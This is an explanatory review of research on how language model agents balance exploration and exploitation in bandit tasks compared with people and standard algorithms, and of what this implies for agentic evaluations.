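# Do language model agents explore like people, and does it matter for agentic evaluations?

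## What exploration is and how it is measured in people

In the study of decisions, exploration means choosing an action for the information it may provide, even if another action looks more rewarding now. Exploitation means choosing the action that looks best given what is already known. Someone new to a town faces this choice at lunch when deciding between the café that was good yesterday and an untried one that may be better or worse. Statisticians and psychologists have studied such choices for decades, mostly through small games, and in recent years researchers have given the same games to language models. This research raises the questions of whether language model agents explore like people and whether the answer matters for the tests that developers and outside evaluators use to judge those agents.

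An agent here is a language model that acts over many steps in an environment and sees the results. The scaffold, sometimes called a harness, is the software that supplies the model's prompts, tools, memory and stopping rules. A run is one attempt at a task. The budget is the limit on the steps, tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) or money that an agent may use in a run. An agentic evaluation tests an agent's ability or safety by scoring what it does over many steps.

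An evaluator uses a limited number of runs to infer how an agent will behave elsewhere. Suppose an agent asked to repair a program settles on the first explanation of the fault and uses its whole budget pursuing it. Its low score may reflect that early commitment more than a lack of skill, and a different scaffold or a hint to look further might have led to a much higher score. Too much exploration can also distort a score, if the agent is still trying things out when the budget ends. Safety evaluators also worry that an agent that tries few actions in a short test may try more in a long deployment, including some that nobody tested. Finding out whether any of this happens in practice requires a way to measure exploration, and the best-developed measures come from experiments on people.

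### The bandit task and regret

Most of those experiments use some form of bandit task, named after the one-armed bandit, or slot machine. A player chooses repeatedly among several options, called arms, each with its own average payoff. The player does not know the averages and sees only the payoff of the arm just chosen. A player learns about an arm only by choosing it, so one who wants to find the best arm sometimes has to choose arms that look worse.

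The usual measure of success is regret, the reward lost compared with always choosing the best arm. *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer, 2002) defines it as an expected value. The gap between each worse arm's average reward and the best arm's is multiplied by the expected number of times the player chooses that worse arm, and the results are added up. If one button gives a point with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.4, each press of the worse button loses 0.2 points on average, so a player who presses it 50 times in 100 has a regret of 10.

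Every player incurs some regret, because finding the best arm requires trying the others. Auer and colleagues start from a 1985 result by Lai and Robbins, who proved that regret must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of choices made. Even a very good player therefore keeps checking the other arms, but less and less often.

### Three rules for choosing

The greedy rule is pure exploitation. The player tries each arm once, then always chooses the arm with the highest average reward so far. With the two buttons above, the first two presses have four possible outcomes.

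| Better button (0.6) | Worse button (0.4) | Probability | What a greedy player does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| pays | fails | 0.36 | stays with the better button for good |
| fails | pays | 0.16 | stays with the worse button for good |
| fails | fails | 0.24 | tries either until one pays, then stays with that one |
| pays | pays | 0.24 | presses one until it fails, then switches to the other |

In the second row, the better button fails and the worse one succeeds, which happens in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of runs. The better button's average is then 0, and it stays at 0 unless the player presses it again. The worse button's average can fall but never reach 0, because its early success stays in the record. So the greedy player never goes back to the better button, and scores about 20 points less over the next 100 presses than it would by pressing that button.

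Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, call this a suffix failure. After some point in the run, the player never chooses the best arm again, and so never gathers the evidence that could correct the mistake, however long the run lasts. They also point out that a suffix failure can happen after any number of initial samples, not just one. The 16% in the example is a minimum. Both buttons fail at first in another 24% of runs, and if the player then breaks ties at random, the worse button is the first to pay in 40% of those, which adds 9.6% of all runs.

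An obvious fix is to press a random button now and then. If the player does so on 10% of choices, half of those presses land on the worse button, and the player loses an average of 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 points per choice. In a short game, that is a small loss for the protection it gives. But the losses continue at the same rate long after the player has enough evidence, so regret grows linearly. Auer and colleagues show that the fix works well if the share of random choices shrinks over time at the right rate, but this requires some advance knowledge of how far apart the buttons' average payoffs are.

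The upper confidence bound rule, or UCB, needs no such knowledge. Before each choice the player computes a score for every arm:

average payoff so far + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the total number of choices so far and n is the number of times the player has chosen this arm. The player takes the arm with the highest score. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, roughly equal to how far the arm's true average could plausibly lie above the observed one. It shrinks each time the player chooses the arm and grows slowly while the player chooses others.

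In a more extreme version of the unlucky start, the worse button pays at every press. After six presses, five of them on the worse button, that button's score is its average of 1 plus a bonus of √(2 ln 6 / 5), or about 1.85. The better button has an average of 0 and a bonus of √(2 ln 6 / 1), so its score is about 1.89. The seventh press therefore goes to the better button, even though it has never paid and the worse button has paid five times. If the worse button had failed along the way, the switch back to the better button would have happened at least as early.

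Auer and colleagues proved that regret under this rule grows only logarithmically, for any payoffs between 0 and 1. For the two buttons, their theorem caps regret at about 40 ln t + 1. Until the game is nearly 1,500 choices long, that cap is more than a player could lose by pressing the worse button every time. UCB may do much better than the cap, but the theorem provides no useful guarantee for a run of a few dozen steps. The size of the bonus is also partly discretionary. When Krishnamurthy and colleagues used UCB as a benchmark for language models, they replaced 2 ln t with 1, a simplification that tends to work well in practice.

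Thompson sampling is an older method, which Agrawal and Goyal (2011), in *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem*, trace to a 1933 article by W. R. Thompson. The player chooses each arm according to its probability of being the best. To do this, the player keeps a probability distribution over the possible averages of each arm, draws one value at random from each distribution and chooses the arm with the highest draw. If the player begins by treating every average between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then after the unlucky start the estimates are 1/3 for the better button and 2/3 for the worse. The player now has a one in six chance of choosing the better button next, whereas a greedy player would not choose it. As results accumulate, the distributions narrow and the player chooses worse arms less and less often. The method had worked well in experiments for years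 before Agrawal and Goyal proved that its expected regret, too, grows only logarithmically.

### Directed and random exploration

People cannot compute the optimal choice, because they would have to average over every possible future up to the end of the game, as *The dynamics of explore–exploit decisions reveal a signal-to-noise mechanism for random exploration* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2021) explains. Psychologists have therefore looked for the shortcuts people use, and have mostly studied two. Directed exploration is choosing an option because it is uncertain; UCB is the textbook example. Random exploration is trying other options because choices are noisy, regardless of how uncertain those options are. Thompson sampling has elements of both, because it chooses using random draws, and the draws for a poorly known option vary more.

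In an ordinary bandit task, people keep choosing the arm that pays well, so the arm they know least about is usually also the one that looks worst. If someone then picks that arm, it is hard to tell whether the choice reflects curiosity or noise. Robert Wilson and colleagues designed the Horizon task in 2014 to separate how much people know about an arm from how well it seems to pay.

Participants play a long series of short games with two slot machines. Each machine gives between 1 and 100 points per play, varying around a fixed average, and one machine has a higher average than the other in every game. For the first four rounds, the experimenter chooses which machine the participant plays. The participant plays one machine once and the other three times in games with unequal information, and each machine twice in games with equal information. The participant then makes either one or six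 free choices, and knows how many from the start of the game. The analysis focuses on the first free choice because the experimenter has controlled what the participant knows up to that point.

The comparison between one and six free choices does most of the work. With a single choice left, information is worthless, so someone who picks the lesser-known machine anyway must have some other reason, or has slipped. With six left, a discovery can pay off five more times. Wang and Wilson (2026), in *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*, use two simple measures. Directed exploration is the rise, from one free choice to six, in how often people pick the machine they have seen only once. Random exploration is the rise in how often they pick the machine with the lower average when they have seen both equally often. (Researchers also fit choice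 models to the same data, which give an information bonus and a noise level for each person.)

In the original experiment, the information bonus was larger in the long games for 25 of 30 participants, and the noise was larger for 28. With six choices ahead in those games, participants were as likely as not to pick the lesser-known machine even when its average so far was 8 points lower. Feng and colleagues, and Wang and Wilson, found both effects again in later samples.

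Part of what is called random exploration may not be random. Wang and Wilson had participants play each game twice, several minutes apart, without telling them that games were repeated. If someone picks the lower-paying machine 20% of the time by chance, their two answers should differ in 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of the pairs. If the numbers on the screen fully determine the choice, the two answers should always agree. The observed rate of disagreement fell between these predictions. At least 14% of the variability in random exploration was a fixed response to what participants saw, which leaves up to 86% that may be chance. Researchers count as noise whatever their model of the choices fails to explain, so measured noise may not all be chance, in machines as well as in people.

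### How much people differ

People differ widely in how much they explore. Anvari, Billinger and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the convergent validity, domain generality, and temporal stability of selected measures*, gave 678 people five different exploration tasks and several questionnaires. In the bandit task, people switched arms on 36% of choices on average, but individuals ranged from never switching to switching every time. In another task, where people could draw samples from the options before deciding, the average number of draws per block ranged from 2 to 100 across people. Age plays some part in these differences, with older adults showing less random exploration on the Horizon task, according to *The dynamics of explore-exploit decisions suggest a threshold mechanism*.

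Someone who explores a lot in one task does not necessarily do so in another. When 254 of the participants came back after a month, their behaviour within each task was fairly stable, with correlations between 0.44 and 0.69. The only statistically reliable correlations between different tasks were 0.17 and 0.23, and Anvari and colleagues could not find a general tendency to explore that fitted the data. One bandit experiment is therefore a weak basis for concluding that a language model explores more or less than people do, because it compares the model with a broad distribution of human behaviour on a single task.

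The Horizon task's measures of exploration are not very stable from one session to the next. Witte, Thalmann and Schulz (2025), in *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality*, tested people on three bandit tasks and retested 175 of them six weeks later. They scored each measure's stability on a scale where 1 means that people keep exactly the same relative positions and 0 means that the first session doesn't help predict the second. In the Horizon task, directed exploration scored 0.300 and the measure closest to random exploration scored 0.105. These scores are low partly because each measure is the difference between two noisy quantities, so it contains the noise from both. How often a person switches arms, a much cruder measure, was more stable in all three tasks, at 0.56 to 0.69.

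Their data also suggest that people don't always seek information. In the short games participants tended to avoid the lesser-known machine, and in the long games they mostly just stopped avoiding it. This still counts as directed exploration because they chose that machine more often in the long games than in the short ones. The set-up may have contributed, since Witte and colleagues used fewer games than the original and did not leave earlier payoffs on the screen. Participants had to remember them, and people with better working memory scored higher on the exploration measures. A language model that reads the whole history of the game in its prompt doesn't have to remember payoffs in this way, which is another reason to check the details before comparing its scores with human ones.

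### Three yardsticks for too little and too much

An evaluator needs a standard to judge whether an agent explores too little or too much. There are three candidates, and writers on the subject do not always make clear which one they mean.

The optimal policy is the rule that earns the most on average over the whole game, given the game's length and the payoffs that might occur. It is a precise standard, but researchers can compute it only for small problems. For larger ones, they usually use UCB or Thompson sampling as a stand-in.

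Human behaviour is another standard for judging a model's exploration. It is the natural one for testing whether models resemble people or can stand in for them in a simulation, but matching it does not show that a model explores the right amount.

The remaining standard is what the task needs, meaning whether more information would improve the agent's later decisions while there is still time to use it. How much exploration this calls for depends heavily on the task. If the two buttons gave a reward with probability 0.9 and 0.1, the unlucky start would occur in only 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of runs, and a greedy player would nearly always do well. Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that very little exploration is enough on easy bandit tasks, and that success on them is not evidence of an ability to explore on harder ones. For a job such as repairing a program, nobody can compute an optimal policy and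 comparable human records may not exist, so the needs of the task are often the only standard an evaluator can use.

The yardsticks can disagree even on the Horizon task. Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2024), in *CogBench*, ran it on models of that period, among them GPT-4 and Claude 1, which are now several generations old. Nearly all of the prominent models earned more than the average person, and nearly all explored less. Measured against people they explored too little; measured by their earnings they lacked nothing. (The experimenters had set the models to give deterministic answers, which may have held down random exploration. One model, LLaMA-2-70-chat, nevertheless scored above people on it, presumably through the fixed kind of variability that Wang and Wilson found in part of human choice.)

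This may be because the task hardly rewards exploration. Witte and colleagues checked whether picking the lesser-known machine at the first free choice of a long game could change a player's view of which machine was better. With their payoffs it never did, because the four dictated rounds had already determined that view. With payoffs from an earlier experiment, it changed the view in 12.5% of the relevant games and improved it in about 9%. The optimal policy has a small information bonus in the long games and no noise. Compared with that policy, people explored too much, because their choices were noisy and, as Wilson and colleagues found in 2014, their information bonus was larger.

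In the restless bandit, another task that Witte and colleagues used, people explored too little. The payoffs of four arms drift over 200 choices, so what a player has learned about them becomes outdated. A player who seeks out uncertain arms earns considerably more, but people avoided them. A language model that copied human behaviour in both tasks would explore somewhat more than the optimum in the Horizon task and too little in the restless bandit.

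## Bandit experiments on models alone

The first studies of exploration in language models used bandit tasks and had no human participants. A program describes the task in a prompt, the model names an option, and the program draws a payoff and adds it to the next prompt. The models in these experiments range from versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that OpenAI released in June 2023 to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in 2026. Developers have since released stronger models than any of these. At least one early weakness has disappeared in newer models, but another still appears in GPT-5.

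### GPT-4 and the five buttons

In early 2024 Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a compressed version of Meta's Llama 2 on a task with five buttons. One button gave a point with probability 0.6, and each of the other four did so with probability 0.4. A run usually lasted 100 choices. The models had no special training for the task and worked only from the prompt.

Small changes in a prompt can change what a model does, so the researchers varied five features of it:

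- The prompt presented the task either as pressing buttons or as choosing advertisements to show to users.
- It either suggested balancing exploration and exploitation or left this out.
- It either listed every past choice and payoff or gave only each button's average and number of presses.
- It asked either for one button or for a set of probabilities, from which the program then drew a button.
- It either asked for the answer alone or allowed extended reasoning, which is text that a model writes to itself before it chooses. Many papers call this chain of thought.

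Combining the two versions of each feature gives 32 prompt designs. The researchers also varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. At temperature zero, the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt.

The simplest design used buttons and the full list of past results, with no hint and no reasoning. In a test of this design with 20 runs of 500 choices each, more than 60% of GPT-4's runs were suffix failures. GPT-4 tended either to settle on the best button very early and stay with it, or to press it a handful of times and never return to it. A greedy player behaves in much the same way. GPT-3.5 did worse than GPT-4, and Llama 2 did worse still.

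Points earned are a poor way to score such runs at this scale. A suffix failure lowers the total over 100 choices by at most 20 points on average. Luck alone moves a single run's total by about 5 points in either direction, and most configurations of GPT-4 had only ten runs. With the plainest prompt, GPT-4 had a higher median reward over 100 choices than UCB, even though half of its ten runs were suffix failures. More and longer runs would have exposed the problem, but every choice requires a separate query to the model, and the project had already used about 200,000 queries to GPT-3.5 and 50,000 to the far more expensive GPT-4.

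Krishnamurthy and colleagues looked for signs in short runs that a method would fail in long ones. One sign is a suffix failure, a run in which the player never chooses the best button in the second half. This happened in 2% of runs for UCB, 48% for the greedy rule and 50% for GPT-4 with the plainest prompt. The other sign is how evenly the player spreads its choices, measured by the use of the least-pressed button, where 1 means perfectly even. A player that still presses all five buttons about equally at the end has gathered information without using it. Two of the designs that asked GPT-4 for probabilities produced no suffix failures but scored 0.41 and 0.49 on evenness, against 0.18 for UCB and 0.28 for Thompson sampling. Longer runs confirmed that both kinds of failure reduce reward.

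Only one configuration passed both checks. It combined GPT-4 with the buttons story, the hint to explore, the summary of past results, extended reasoning and a temperature of zero. Each prompt also had to end with a reminder to reason. Without it, GPT-4 often skipped the reasoning, and three runs in ten were suffix failures.

If five runs in ten fail, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 80%. Even 20% is far above UCB's 2%, so the finding that GPT-4 explored badly with the plainest prompt is fairly safe. The finding that it needed a summary is less safe. In a follow-up with 40 runs of 200 choices, 3% of runs (about one) were suffix failures with the summary and 12% (about five) with the full list, but the version with the full list had the higher median reward. Cost also limited the main tests of GPT-4 to ten configurations, so they covered fewer prompts than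 the 32 designs suggest.

### Failing to explore or failing to read the results

A model can miss the best button because it never gathers information or because it misinterprets the information it gathers. The cause is hard to tell from single choices. Krishnamurthy and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 ready-made histories and asked for the next press. With two prompt designs that failed over whole runs, its choices fell within the range of those made by UCB and Thompson sampling, two standard bandit algorithms.

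Harris and Slivkins (2026), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, tested models on a task that required no exploration. They gave models a finished history with the same number of results for each of five buttons and asked which button had the best record. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often got this wrong, especially when the history was long or the averages were close. GPT-5-mini got it right every time. So part of what looked like poor exploration in 2024 was probably trouble with adding up a long list, and newer models have largely overcome it on tasks this simple.

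Models still fall short on harder bandit problems. In a contextual bandit, the best option depends on the situation, so a short table of averages cannot replace the history. Harris and Slivkins built one in which numbers on a screen changed what each button paid. GPT-5 models did better than GPT-4 models of similar size, but the payoffs followed a straight line, which made linear regression, a standard method of fitting a straight-line relationship to data, hard to beat. In another version, the situations were descriptions of things in a room and the options were actions such as eating the food. The payoffs no longer followed a straight line, and regression found the best action only 70% of the time. Every configuration of GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o they tested still did worse.

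Reading errors do not account for all of the models' failures, because a model can explore too little even when its results are summarized for it. *EVOLVE* (Nie, Su and colleagues, 2024) introduced BanditBench, a set of 16 ordinary bandit tasks and two contextual ones about recommending films. The researchers ran Google's Gemma and Gemini 1.5 models 30 times per task. Gemini 1.5 Flash received a summary of each option's record, so it did not have to add up a long list. On tasks with all-or-nothing payoffs, it had chosen the best option 9.3% of the time after 100 choices and 10.7% after 1,000, while UCB improved from 32.7% to 65.0%. After 100 choices, Flash had chosen its least-used option 10% as often as it would have in an even split, compared with 82% for UCB.

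Nie and colleagues measured overall performance by win rate, the share of comparisons with other models and methods in which a method earned significantly more reward. The results for the two larger models and UCB show how much the models' performance depends on what the prompt includes.

| Information in the prompt | Gemini 1.5 Flash, ordinary bandits | Gemini 1.5 Pro, ordinary bandits | Gemini 1.5 Flash, film tasks | Gemini 1.5 Pro, film tasks |
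|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full list of past results | 27.7% | 45.5% | 0.0% | 7.1% |
| Summary for each option | 34.8% | 60.0% | not tested | not tested |
| UCB's estimate and uncertainty bonus for each option | 32.2% | 59.6% | 46.4% | 64.3% |
| UCB itself, for comparison | 90.6% | 90.6% | 96.4% | 96.4% |

Doing UCB's arithmetic for the model added nothing to a plain summary in the ordinary bandits, but it helped a great deal in the film tasks, where no simple summary exists. The small Gemma models could not use this help, and the 9-billion-parameter version did slightly worse with it than with the full list.

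### Choosing between two helpers

A bandit task can also represent a choice that agents increasingly face, which is which other agent to ask for help. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, July 2026) tested this by having a model pass simple arithmetic questions to one of two simulated helpers, which answered correctly with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5. Each prompt gave both helpers' records, asked the model to reason, and noted that a helper with few attempts might be underexplored. Much the same aids had worked for GPT-4 with five buttons.

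The researchers ran GPT-4, GPT-5 and the small open model Qwen2.5-7B 30 times each, with 50 questions per run. Each model sent nearly all its questions to one helper in some runs and nearly all to the other helper in the rest. The models usually settled on a helper within the first few rounds, and often chose the worse one. UCB's runs formed a single cluster that leaned towards the better helper.

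Some of these results are weaker evidence of poor exploration than they appear. Fifty questions are too few to reliably distinguish a helper that is right 60% of the time from one that is right 50% of the time. Even a player who sent 25 questions to each would see the worse one ahead about one time in five. The same split also appeared when both helpers were right 50% of the time, where settling on one doesn't lower the expected score. A version in which one helper was right 10% of the time and the other 50% gives stronger evidence. Qwen2.5-7B still frequently gave almost all its questions to the worse helper, a mistake that a few tries of the other would have corrected. GPT-5 spread its choices more widely than the other two models in several versions, but it also often ended up using one helper almost exclusively.

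Choi and colleagues saw similar behaviour when the helpers were real models. In a group working on difficult science questions, GPT-5 consulted Qwen2.5-7B in 294 of 297 interactions and hardly ever tried the two other small models. GPT-5 therefore had little evidence that Qwen2.5-7B was the right choice, although it may have been.

Another test gives better evidence of harm. Ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B each held a different document, and the copy with the useful document changed from question to question. Copies that chose their own partners had higher regret than copies with random partners, although their prompts included an instruction to balance exploration and exploitation.

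### Knowing the rule and following it

Choi and colleagues tested whether giving Qwen2.5-7B a rule would help it explore. The model chose between two helpers whose success probabilities were 0.6 and 0.4. With the ordinary prompt, it sent most of its last ten questions to the worse helper in 50% of runs. This fell to 23.3% when the prompt included the UCB formula, and to zero when a separate program calculated the UCB scores and the model only had to choose. Qwen2.5-7B could follow correct scores but could not be relied on to apply the formula itself.

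In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) asked the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate each button's score and act on the result. Over 64 runs of 50 steps, the written calculation identified the right button 87% of the time. But after a correct calculation, the model chose that button only 21% of the time and took the greedy action 58% of the time (64% in the paper's introduction). The greedy action was defined as the highest-scoring button among those the model had already tried. The researchers call this difference between what the model calculates and what it does the knowing-doing gap.

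A greedy choice here means pressing the highest-scoring button among those already tried. That button can differ from the highest-scoring button overall only when the top score belongs to an untried button, and UCB always gives priority to untried buttons. So the model typically worked out that it should try a new button, then pressed a familiar one. This fits Gemma 2's behavior without the formula. On tasks with ten buttons, the two larger versions tried 6.5 on average, and hardly any new ones after about the tenth step. Without extended reasoning, all versions tried only about a quarter of the buttons.

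The smallest version, with 2 billion parameters, made the cruder mistake of repeating whichever action was most frequent in its history. When Schmied and colleagues gave it histories in which one action appeared many times, it chose that action up to 96% of the time, regardless of the reward. The 27-billion-parameter version did so only 14% of the time, but it was still greedy, which is harder to notice because each greedy choice looks sensible on its own.

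Schmied and colleagues then trained the two smaller versions with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that earn reward. The outputs were the model's own written reasoning and button choices, and the reward came from the payoffs. Regret fell for both versions. The smallest tried about 40% of ten buttons before training and a little over half afterwards. It also copied frequent actions less, but still had a strong tendency to copy actions that had appeared very many times. Adding an extra point for choosing an untried button during training raised the share of buttons tried to about 70%.

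According to the abstract, training also narrows the knowing-doing gap. In the main text, however, the researchers measure the gap only in the 27-billion-parameter model, and they trained only the smaller models. It is therefore unclear how much training narrows the gap.

Training a model to copy a good algorithm works better than having it learn from payoffs, at least on bandits. When Schmied and colleagues trained the smallest Gemma 2 on records of UCB's choices, its regret came close to UCB's. Nie and colleagues did the same with Gemini 1.5 Flash and raised its win rate on ordinary bandits to 65.6%, above the best score of the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro without such training. Training on easy tasks with five options also raised Flash's win rate on hard tasks with 20 options, from 34.0% to 48.4%. Showing the models examples of UCB's choices in the prompt, instead of training on them, helped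 Flash but hurt Pro.

Schmied and colleagues also tested a remedy that requires no training: the scaffold tried every button once before the model took over. This was the most effective of the fixes they compared. The 27-billion-parameter model then came close to UCB, so a small change to the scaffold removed most of the model's apparent weakness.

These models are all small or old by the standards of late 2026, and Schmied and colleagues call for research on frontier models. The training results apply to newer models mainly as a warning against generalising from one model to the next, because how much a model explores depends partly on what its developer rewarded, and that can change with every release.

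### What the options are called

Most of these experiments use buttons whose names reveal nothing, whereas real options usually have informative names, so an agent may have a favourite before it has tried anything. In *Semantic Bandits* (August 2026), Austin, Suleman and Cheung studied how names affect exploration. The three options gave 75, 50 and 25 points on average, and each run lasted ten turns. In the helpful condition, the best option had the most attractive name. In the misleading condition, the researchers swapped the names of the best and worst options.

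Their main results come from a version without noise, where trying each option once is enough to find the best. Compared with always choosing the best option, a player loses 0 + 25 + 50 = 75 points by trying all three once and 500 points by always choosing the worst. The researchers divide regret by 500, so 0 means always choosing the best option and 1 means always choosing the worst. A player who tries each option once and then stays with the best scores 75/500 = 0.15, which is what UCB scored.

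The names had the strongest effects in a task where the model recommends clothes to a user. The prompt describes the user's preferences and the climate.

| Names of the options | Qwen3-32B | OLMo-3.1 32B | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| Rank labels such as "Highest Reward", helpful | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Rank labels, misleading | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
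| Words such as "excellent" or "awful", helpful | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Words such as "excellent" or "awful", misleading | 0.34 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| Clothes suited to the weather, helpful | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Clothes suited to the weather, misleading | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.56 |

When the options were labeled with random strings, Qwen3-32B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite explored about as well as UCB. When the options had misleading rank labels, OLMo-3.1 32B chose the one called "Highest Reward" on every turn of every run, even though another option gave three times the reward.

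It is reasonable to give some weight to an option's name. In the helpful condition, the models that did so beat UCB because they skipped tries that would have taught them nothing useful. But a model that trusts the name completely can improve on UCB's regret by at most 0.15, and its regret can be worse by 0.85 if the name is wrong. With ten turns to play, a quick check of the other options is worth the turns it takes.

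Austin and colleagues ran each condition only ten times and say that firm statistical claims would need more runs. That matters for the smaller differences in the table, but hardly for a difference between 0.00 and 1.00. The comparison between models is less reliable, because the researchers limited the reasoning of OLMo and Qwen3 to 150 tokens but left Gemini's unlimited. Gemini's better results may be partly due to longer reasoning. Even with unlimited reasoning, its regret rose to nearly four times UCB's when clothes had misleading names.

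The models also explored much more when the researchers subtracted 100 points from every payoff, which made the options worth −25, −50 and −75 but left the best option ahead by the same margin. With misleading rank labels in the clothing task, Qwen3-32B's regret dropped from 0.90 to 0.15 and OLMo's from 1.00 to 0.38. In a separate test that fixed the first choice and its payoff, OLMo and Qwen3 switched options on the next turn far more often when the payoff was below zero. Gemini did so only when the options were names of clothes. Austin and colleagues suggest that models learn from their training text what scores usually look like, and so treat a negative number as a failure. A player who knows nothing about the scale might sensibly do the same. An evaluator who reports penalties instead of points may therefore see more exploration on an otherwise identical task.

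Instructions can counter the effect of names. In the clothing task with misleading rank labels, a warning that names might mislead reduced OLMo's regret only slightly, from 1.00 to 0.87. Adding the sentence "Make sure to explore" reduced it to 0.25. For Gemini, with misleading names for clothes, the warning alone reduced regret from 0.56 to 0.18. When the names were helpful, the same instructions usually increased regret, because the models used turns on worse options they would otherwise have ignored.

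An agent that scores well on a test with natural, accurate names may have learned from its results, or it may have guessed correctly at the start and never checked. Austin and colleagues point out that the two look the same until the agent meets a setting where the names are wrong. An evaluator could tell them apart by running the same task with neutral or swapped names.

Prior knowledge becomes much more valuable when there are too many options to try. Harris and Slivkins also asked models to pick a short list from 1,682 films for a given user, then had UCB learn the user's taste from that list over 1,000 recommendations. UCB scored about 735 points with ten-film lists from Mistral-7B, 672 with lists from Qwen-2.5, and 570 with ten random films. The model gets no feedback while it makes the list. It proposes films worth trying, and UCB does the exploring in the usual sense, although Harris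 and Slivkins describe the model's part as exploration. The result shows that even small models can be good at proposing options, but it is little evidence that they would be good at exploring them.

### Agents that can write the algorithm themselves

UCB takes only a few lines of code. An agent that can run programs could write it, follow its output and do as well as UCB, even if the underlying model explores badly when it chooses buttons by itself. Much of the evidence above is consistent with this. Gemma 2 usually worked out the UCB scores correctly, and Qwen2.5-7B chose well once a program had calculated them.

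Harris and Slivkins tested code tools directly, though only for exploitation. On the contextual task with numbers on a screen, access to Python improved both GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and GPT-4 with Python did better than GPT-5.2 without it. The GPT-4 experiment cost about $70 and took more than six hours with Python, compared with a few dollars and under five minutes without it. On the task with descriptions of a room, GPT-4o with Python did worse than every other configuration they tried. They did not test GPT-5 models with code because those models were not set up to use the tool at the time. None of the experiments described here tested a recent agent with a code tool on a complete bandit task, which a capable agent might well find easy.

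Bandit scores may therefore underrate what such an agent can do on problems that come with a list of options and a number after each choice. Most of the work people give agents does not come in that form. An agent repairing a program, for example, has to come up with possible causes of the fault and decide what would count as evidence for each. Krishnamurthy and colleagues raised a similar problem in 2024 about the summary that had helped GPT-4. That summary is easy to write when there are five buttons, but in a more complex setting, deciding what to include is itself a hard problem.

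## Experiments that give people and models the same task

Experiments on models alone can show how far a model falls short of a good algorithm, but to find out whether models explore like people, researchers have to give both the same game. They also have to infer how each player was choosing from a record of its choices, because a player who tries an unfamiliar option to learn about it may finish with the same score as one who picks it by accident.

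*Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (Binz and Schulz, 2022) made an early comparison of this kind. It tested the largest version of GPT-3 on a text version of the Horizon task, in which players have either one or six free choices between two machines, and compared the results with human data from an earlier study. GPT-3 had lower regret than people, averaging 2.72 points against 3.24. In the long games, people started worse than GPT-3 but improved more and had caught up by the end. GPT-3 showed no directed exploration, since it was no more likely to try the lesser-known machine with six choices left than with one. It strongly preferred the machine it had seen more often, even when it had no reason to. Binz and Schulz think this preference came partly from training on text, where a phrase that has just appeared is likely to appear again.

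Binz and Schulz also say GPT-3 shows a rudimentary form of random exploration. However, they had set the model to give deterministic answers, so when it picked the lower-paying machine, its choice was a fixed response to the prompt rather than random. The Horizon task also hardly rewards exploration, so GPT-3's low regret is little evidence of how it would do where exploration matters more.

### A stable task and a drifting one

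*Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares people and models on two bandit tasks. The researchers took the human results from two earlier studies and based the models' prompts on the instructions in those studies.

In the stable task, 45 people recruited online each played 20 games of ten choices between two slot machines. Each machine's average payout was fixed within a game and drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10, so players could lose points as well as win them. In the drifting task, 31 people, all men and mostly students, made 300 choices among four machines. The average payouts started at 20, 40, 60 and 80 points and then drifted randomly, with a slight pull towards 50.

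The researchers tested three models that answer directly by default (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3), with and without a prompt to think out loud. They also tested two reasoning models, o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each with reasoning set high and again with it low or off, and DeepSeek-R1, which always reasons. Each configuration played 300 games of the stable task and 15 runs of the drifting one. The main experiments ran between March and August 2025, and developers have released several generations of models since.

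People and models received the same information in different forms. People clicked coloured buttons or squares, saw the points from that choice, and had to keep track of earlier results themselves. The models received a text prompt that described them as human players and listed every past choice and payoff. Zhang and colleagues justify using text by arguing that screenshots would have tested the models' ability to interpret images as well as their strategy. That is reasonable, but the models still had an advantage in memory.

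### The softmax choice rule

To describe how each player chose, the researchers fitted a softmax rule, which turns a score for each machine into a probability of choosing it:

score = Q + φ × S + ρ (with ρ added only for the machine chosen last time)

probability of choosing a machine = exp(β × its score) / the sum of exp(β × score) over all machines

Q is the machine's estimated average payoff and S is the uncertainty of that estimate. The researchers calculate both with a standard learning formula, the Kalman filter, from the payoffs the player has seen. Q and S are therefore what an ideal learner would believe, and the player's own beliefs may differ. The fit then finds the values of three parameters that best match the player's choices:

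- β, the inverse temperature, sets how strongly the scores determine the choice. At zero the player chooses at random, and at very high values the player always takes the machine with the highest score.
- φ, the uncertainty bonus, is the number of points that each unit of uncertainty adds to a machine's appeal. A positive value is the sign of directed exploration.
- ρ, perseveration, is the number of points that a machine gains from being the last one chosen.

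Suppose a player in the stable task has played machine A three times, including on the last turn, and machine B once. A's estimated average is 5 points with an uncertainty of 1.8, and B's is 3 points with an uncertainty of 3.0. The average fitted values for people in this task were roughly β = 0.44, φ = 1.1 and ρ = 1.1. With those values, A scores 5 + 1.1 × 1.8 + 1.1 = 8.08 and B scores 3 + 1.1 × 3.0 = 6.30. The difference is 1.78, so the chance of choosing B is 1 / (1 + exp(0.44 × 1.78)), or about 31%.

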